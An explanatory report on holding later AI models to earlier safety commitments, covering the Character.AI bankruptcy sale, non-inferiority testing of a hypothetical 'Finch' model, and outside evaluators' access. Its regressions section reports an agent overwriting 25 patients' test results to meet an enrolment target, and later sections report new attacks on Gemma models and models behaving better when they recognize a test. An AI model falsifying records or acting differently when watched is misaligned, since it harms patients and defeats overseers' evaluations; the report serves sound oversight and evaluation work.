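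Character.AI's privacy policy allowed it to disclose data when selling its assets, but another notice on its website stated that it did not sell personal information for money. A chatbot had apparently told a user, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that this ambiguity led the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, to ask for an ombudsman. *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that Judge Brendan Shannon approved one on November 17, with the narrower role the company had proposed rather than the states' broader version. The ombudsman's job was to advise the judge on users' privacy, and that advice would not settle how a new owner's chatbots should treat children.

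The lead bidder, Smirks and Pangs, was formed on November 13, the day before Character.AI chose it, according to Qazinform's *Character.AI data sale faces growing opposition from U.S. states* (2026). Its initial offer of $10 million covered the website, apps, models, training data and users' conversations. The US Trustee and the ombudsman dropped their objections to its role as lead bidder after it disclosed that the fund Octave was financing it. They could still challenge other parts of the sale, according to Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026), which also reported the dropped objections.

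The coalition, by then 42 attorneys general, asked the judge to reject the proposed terms. The data came from more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. The states argued that nothing in the agreement restricted what the buyer could do with the data afterward, according to Engadget's *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI*. Exame reports a clause stating that the existing policies allow the buyer to keep using the data for the same purposes and in the same way. But that is a statement by Character.AI, the seller, about what its policies allow, which is weaker than a promise by the buyer to follow them.

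The states also argued that bankruptcy does not suspend state law (Athrappully, 2026, *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information*). They cited a federal statute that requires a bankrupt company to obey state law while it manages its property. That is a good argument about Character.AI's own conduct, but it doesn't by itself require a buyer to keep the company's voluntary promises.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction planned for December 1 with a bid that included $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Character.AI valued the whole bid at just over $32 million. Disney won a separate license for $20 million. Character.AI announced that the accounts and data of users under 18 would not go to Smirks and Pangs.

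Excluding those accounts addresses one of the states' main objections but leaves two gaps. The 2.1 million figure includes only users who gave an age under 18, so the sale may still include the conversations of children who claimed to be adults. The exclusion also covers only existing accounts, not those of children who sign up later. Smirks and Pangs could reopen open-ended chat to teenagers even without buying any children's data, unless the sale terms or the law prevented it.

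The new owner may also have few people who know how the age restrictions work, because Disney had already agreed to hire most of the staff. At Twitter, longtime employees blocked an instruction that would have violated the company's FTC order. Smirks and Pangs may have no such employees, and no order for them to cite.

The sale was not final by December 4. Judge Shannon was due to consider it on December 7 and 8, but the attorneys general and the privacy ombudsman had asked for a seven-day delay (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*).

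A company's buyer can take on its earlier promises. In the 2025 bankruptcy of 23andMe, a genetic testing company, the winning bidder agreed to follow the existing privacy policy and add further protections. The bidder was a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder. The ombudsman doubted that typical customers had understood that the company might sell their data in bankruptcy. The company had updated its privacy statement 22 times since 2007, according to Hashed & Salted's *23andMe Bankruptcy*.

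Judge Shannon could similarly approve the Character.AI sale on the condition that Smirks and Pangs, and anyone who later buys the service from it, keep minors out of open-ended chats on every model. The buyer might offer less money or walk away. When the bookseller Borders went bankrupt, an ombudsman recommended that Barnes & Noble get customers' consent before taking their data, and Barnes & Noble replied that this would destroy the value of the deal. Smirks and Pangs would probably find a limit on minors easier to accept, since it is not getting minors' accounts.

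Character.AI expects to complete the sales around December 31, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). Chatbot safety laws in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut are due to take effect the next day. Smirks and Pangs would have to follow these laws for its users in those states, even if it kept none of Character.AI's promises.

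## Testing whether a later model keeps the commitment

A promise, order or contract about every Finch model is useful only if someone can tell whether Finch 3 complies. This is easy if Harrow promised thirty days of testing, because anyone with the dates can count the days. It is much harder if Harrow promised that later models would be at least as safe as Finch 2, because someone has to measure the safety of both models and decide how large a difference matters.

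Developers' safety frameworks do little to establish whether a later model keeps an earlier commitment, because a comparison with the previous model is not among the nine common elements that METR lists. Finch 3 could refuse fewer hacking requests than Finch 2 without crossing any threshold in its developer's framework.

### What a fair comparison needs

As a baseline, the tester needs an exact copy of Finch 2 with the filters and instructions it had when customers used it. The tester then has to give Finch 2 and the later model the same test, with the same tools and grading rules.

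Records of everyday use are a poor way to test whether a later model keeps a commitment. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) sorted 14,420 real conversations from India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan by the model that had answered. The share of high-risk conversations rose from GPT‑3.5 to GPT‑5.1 in all four countries, and in Brazil it rose from 6.2% to 34.6%. But the newer models had answered later conversations, when people may have been asking harder questions, so the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from the models.

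The parties also have to agree on a margin, the amount by which Finch 3 may do worse. Harrow should not run the test alone, because many answers are borderline, such as one that explains an attack but leaves out a key command. A lenient grader could easily move the result by half a percentage point.

### A worked example

Suppose Harrow promises that no later model's failure rate on a hacking test will exceed Finch 2's by more than 0.5 percentage points. An independent tester sends each model 2,000 requests and counts every helpful answer as a failure. Finch 2 fails 20 times (1%) and Finch 3 fails 24 times (1.2%). The 0.2-point gap is within the margin, but another 2,000 requests would probably give a different gap.

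The tester can allow for this with a one-sided 95% upper bound. If the tester repeated the whole exercise many times, a bound calculated this way would be at or above the true gap about 95% of the time. The first step is to find the standard error, which measures how much the gap typically varies by chance:

√(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 2,000 + 0.012 × 0.988 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.0033, or 0.33 points

Multiplying this by 1.645, the standard figure for a one-sided 95% bound, gives 0.54 points. Adding the measured gap gives an upper bound of about 0.74 points. That is above the margin, so Harrow has not shown that Finch 3 complies.

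| Requests per model | Finch 2 failures | Finch 3 failures | Measured gap (points) | Upper bound (points) | Compliance shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 24 | 0.20 | 0.74 | No |
| 2,000 | 20 | 20 | 0.00 | 0.52 | No |
| 10,000 | 100 | 120 | 0.20 | 0.44 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 100 | 126 | 0.26 | 0.51 | No |

With 2,000 requests, Harrow could not show compliance even if the two models got identical scores. A no-worse clause therefore has to specify the number of test requests as well as the margin.

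These calculations treat the two sets of results as independent. If both models get the same 2,000 requests, they will often fail on the same ones, and the tester can compare them using only the requests where their results differ. Suppose both models fail on 16 requests, Finch 2 alone fails on four, and Finch 3 alone fails on eight. The upper bound then drops to about 0.48 points, and Harrow just passes. That result is fragile because it depends on only twelve requests. The parties should choose the method before the test, or Harrow will choose it after seeing the scores.

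Harrow can fail to show compliance without having broken its promise. On the first row's numbers, Finch 3 might even be slightly safer than Finch 2. A hospital that had to prove Finch 3 was more than 0.5 points worse would lose on this evidence, so a small test would protect Harrow. Requiring Harrow to prove compliance before launch gives it a reason to pay for a large test.

Medical researchers use the same method, called a non-inferiority test, to check that a new treatment is not much worse than the standard one. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* explains that under regulators' guidelines, one margin is based on how much of the standard treatment's benefit the new one must preserve, and another on the smallest clinically acceptable difference. The narrower margin should apply. The paper warns that researchers may choose wide margins to avoid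 the time and cost of huge trials.

Harrow would have the same temptation. A margin of 0.5 percentage points would let the failure rate rise from Finch 2's 1% to 1.5%. If people sent Finch a million hacking requests, it could help with up to 5,000 more of them. With half the margin, testing an equally safe model would take roughly four times as many requests, which is affordable if software can grade the answers but expensive if experts have to read them.

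### Drift across releases

If Harrow compares each model only with the one before, small losses add up. With a margin of 0.5 percentage points, six releases could raise the failure rate from 1% to 4%, while a fixed comparison with Finch 2 would keep the limit at 1.5%.

Making Harrow prove compliance slows the drift but does not stop it. A model whose true failure rate is 0.5 percentage points higher would pass only about 5% of the time, but a smaller decline could still pass. If each model is tested on 10,000 requests, Finch 3 could fail 125 times to Finch 2's 100 and pass, and Finch 4 could then fail slightly more often than Finch 3 and also pass.

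Drug trials have the same problem, known as "bio-creep". If drug B is not much worse than drug A, and drug C is not much worse than drug B, C may have lost much of A's benefit without anyone noticing. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine trials, recommends basing margins at least partly on the original drug's own trials against a placebo.

For AI models, a fixed baseline means keeping the old model in working order. Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights would help, but a tester would also need the old filters and software. A fixed baseline also allows later models to lose the gains made since it was set. If Finch 5 fails only 0.2% of the time, Finch 6 could go back to 1.4% and still comply. The parties could lower the limit whenever a large test shows a clear improvement, though Harrow might then resist paying for large tests.

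### Measured regressions

Newer models are sometimes less safe than the ones they replace. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 tasks, each with two sets of instructions. The tasks tempted an AI agent to break a rule to meet a target. In one, the agent had to invite at least 50 patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. One model overwrote the other 25 patients' test results so that they would qualify.

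The newer model misbehaved more often in four families and less often in five. Only two of these changes were clearly larger than chance would explain, and both were increases. Grok's rate of misconduct rose from 40% to 62.8% between versions 4.1 and 4.20, and GPT's rose from 6.3% to 21.2% between versions 5.1 and 5.5. In three other families, misconduct became clearly less severe.

Other AI models graded the results without human checks, and 40 invented tasks are a small sample. The 95% range for GPT's increase ran from about 5 to 26 points, so the size of the regression is very uncertain. Even an increase at the bottom of that range would far exceed a margin of 0.5 points.

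Other studies are more encouraging. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that newer models tended to be safer, improving steadily in the Claude and GPT families and less consistently in Gemini and Qwen. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tested seven model families on programming. In every family, the newest model was better than the first at writing code that was secure and worked. But the newest proprietary models had become worse at avoiding one flaw, in which a program reads memory outside the area it should.

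GPT models therefore improved on one safety test and got worse on another, although the studies may not have compared the same versions. A single average could hide the decline, so a no-worse clause should set a separate limit for each type of harm.

Testing one model in a generation may not be enough either. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, in Google's Gemini models. The larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash in generation 2.5, but slightly less sycophantic in generation 3.0. Harrow could not conclude from Finch 3's pass that Wren was safe.

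### How tests age

Reusing the same questions is the simplest way to make two comparisons match, but fixed questions gradually stop working. Once published, they may end up in Finch 3's training data even if Harrow does not put them there deliberately. Old tricks also become too easy to resist, and once both models refuse every request, the test can't distinguish between them.

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) shows that old attacks can be a misleading test of a newer model. It used an automated search to develop new attacks on three generations of Google's Gemma models. The attacks succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3, a higher rate than on Gemma 2, and 12.3% of the time on Gemma 4. Attacks developed for one generation succeeded only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time on another. A tester who only replayed Finch 2's old attacks might conclude that Finch 3 was very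 safe, when a new search would find many ways to misuse it.

Gemma 3 was the first Gemma generation to handle images, and the paper suggests that the changes this required may have disrupted the model's safety training, though it could not rule out other causes. It recommends a full safety review after any such change. A test made of written questions would miss most of what an agent such as Harrow Desk can do.

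Models may also follow their rules more strictly when they recognize a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of noticing an artificial situation in about 13% of automated scenarios, according to LiFO, a Greek news site. If Finch 3 is better than Finch 2 at spotting tests, its score could improve while its everyday behavior gets worse. Monitoring models in everyday use can help, but no method catches everything.

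The best way to deal with aging tests is probably to keep Finch 2 as the baseline and replace the requests. For each release, the tester would write new requests, keep them secret until the test, and give them to both Finch 2 and the new model. The tester would also spend equal time searching for attacks on each. Harrow could fairly object that it did not know in advance what its model had to pass. To address this, the clause could specify the types of request and the grading rules, and the requests would be equally new to Finch 2.

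New kinds of product will still need new kinds of test, which may not exist yet. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems were changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to an AI medical device before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer includes a "predetermined change control plan" in its application to sell the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer does not need a new application for each change it covers. Other changes can still require one, as Brown and Szewczyk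 (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has been through this process. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for correctly ruling it out. The final test used patients whose data had not been used in training. The plan also required comparing the update with the previous version in subgroups of patients, to confirm that it was no worse for any of them. Fixed targets keep performance from slipping below the original standard over successive updates, and the subgroup comparison can reveal a regression that an average would hide.

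Much of this would work for Finch. When Harrow launched Finch 2, it could agree with a regulator on which later updates it could make, such as fixing errors or adding languages. The plan would set a limit for each type of misuse and require separate test results for each language, since a model may refuse a request in English but answer it in Thai. Harrow would get quick approval for routine updates, and the regulator would settle the tests before Harrow had a finished product to defend.

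Other parts would transfer badly. Fibresolve does one job, and doctors can check its answers against patients' diagnoses. Finch answers questions on almost any subject, so no fixed test can cover all its uses. Hackers also change their methods to get around Finch's safeguards, whereas diseases don't change in response to Fibresolve.

The biggest difficulty is the size of the change. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* explains that an FDA plan does not permit new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. By that standard, a plan could cover Finch 2.1, but Finch 3 would need a new application. American law does not generally require developers to get approval for general-purpose models, so even with a plan for Finch 2, Harrow could launch Finch 3 without approval. The FDA's default rule that significant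 changes outside the plan require another review may therefore be more valuable than the plan itself.

The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for high-risk systems. A change does not require a new assessment if the provider defined it during the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be. A vague definition, such as "improvements to the model", could cover almost anything.

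Medical regulation hasn't solved the problem of gradual decline either. The FDA had authorized more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, according to *AEGIS*, and manufacturers generally lock them after authorization. But the agency's adverse event database cannot capture gradual decline, because no one has to report it.

### Who checks now

Developers mostly choose their own outside evaluators and decide what those evaluators can see. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give evaluators much deeper access, close to an employee's.

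Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-level access. The company argued that evaluators should not own shares in the developer they assess. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic is creating three levels of access and that METR has the highest.

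On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of groups but thought the terms fell short of what Sam Altman had promised.

| Evaluator | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff have office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic cannot veto findings; it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question |
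| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six researchers have four months with selected models, training records and staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones (*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026) reported that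 METR's assessment would be narrower than the one it had proposed. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledged the narrower scope.

By December 4, Apollo's head of research was complaining too, saying OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). An assessment that narrow could not show whether OpenAI's next model was safer or more dangerous than its last.

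Evaluators have also had little time before launches. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR had two weeks with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max and the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with GPT‑5.5. The British government's institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its launch. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT‑5.5, and a developer can keep changing a model after such tests. Someone should therefore confirm that the released model is the one the evaluators tested.

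Public authorities could make checking less dependent on developers' consent. The European Commission can already demand access to a model, but the American and British institutes still rely on voluntary cooperation. National Law Review notes that the 2026 White House accord calls for outside auditors but doesn't require them to publish their reports.

Three states have begun building a system of independent audits, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Illinois requires developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year and sets rules on auditors' access and publishing the results. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors. California will register AI auditors and bar unregistered ones from offering audits.

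A developer could release several models between yearly audits, but an auditor could still test all of them if the developer had kept working copies. California is convening working groups to set standards for auditors, and those standards could require auditors to compare each release with a fixed baseline.
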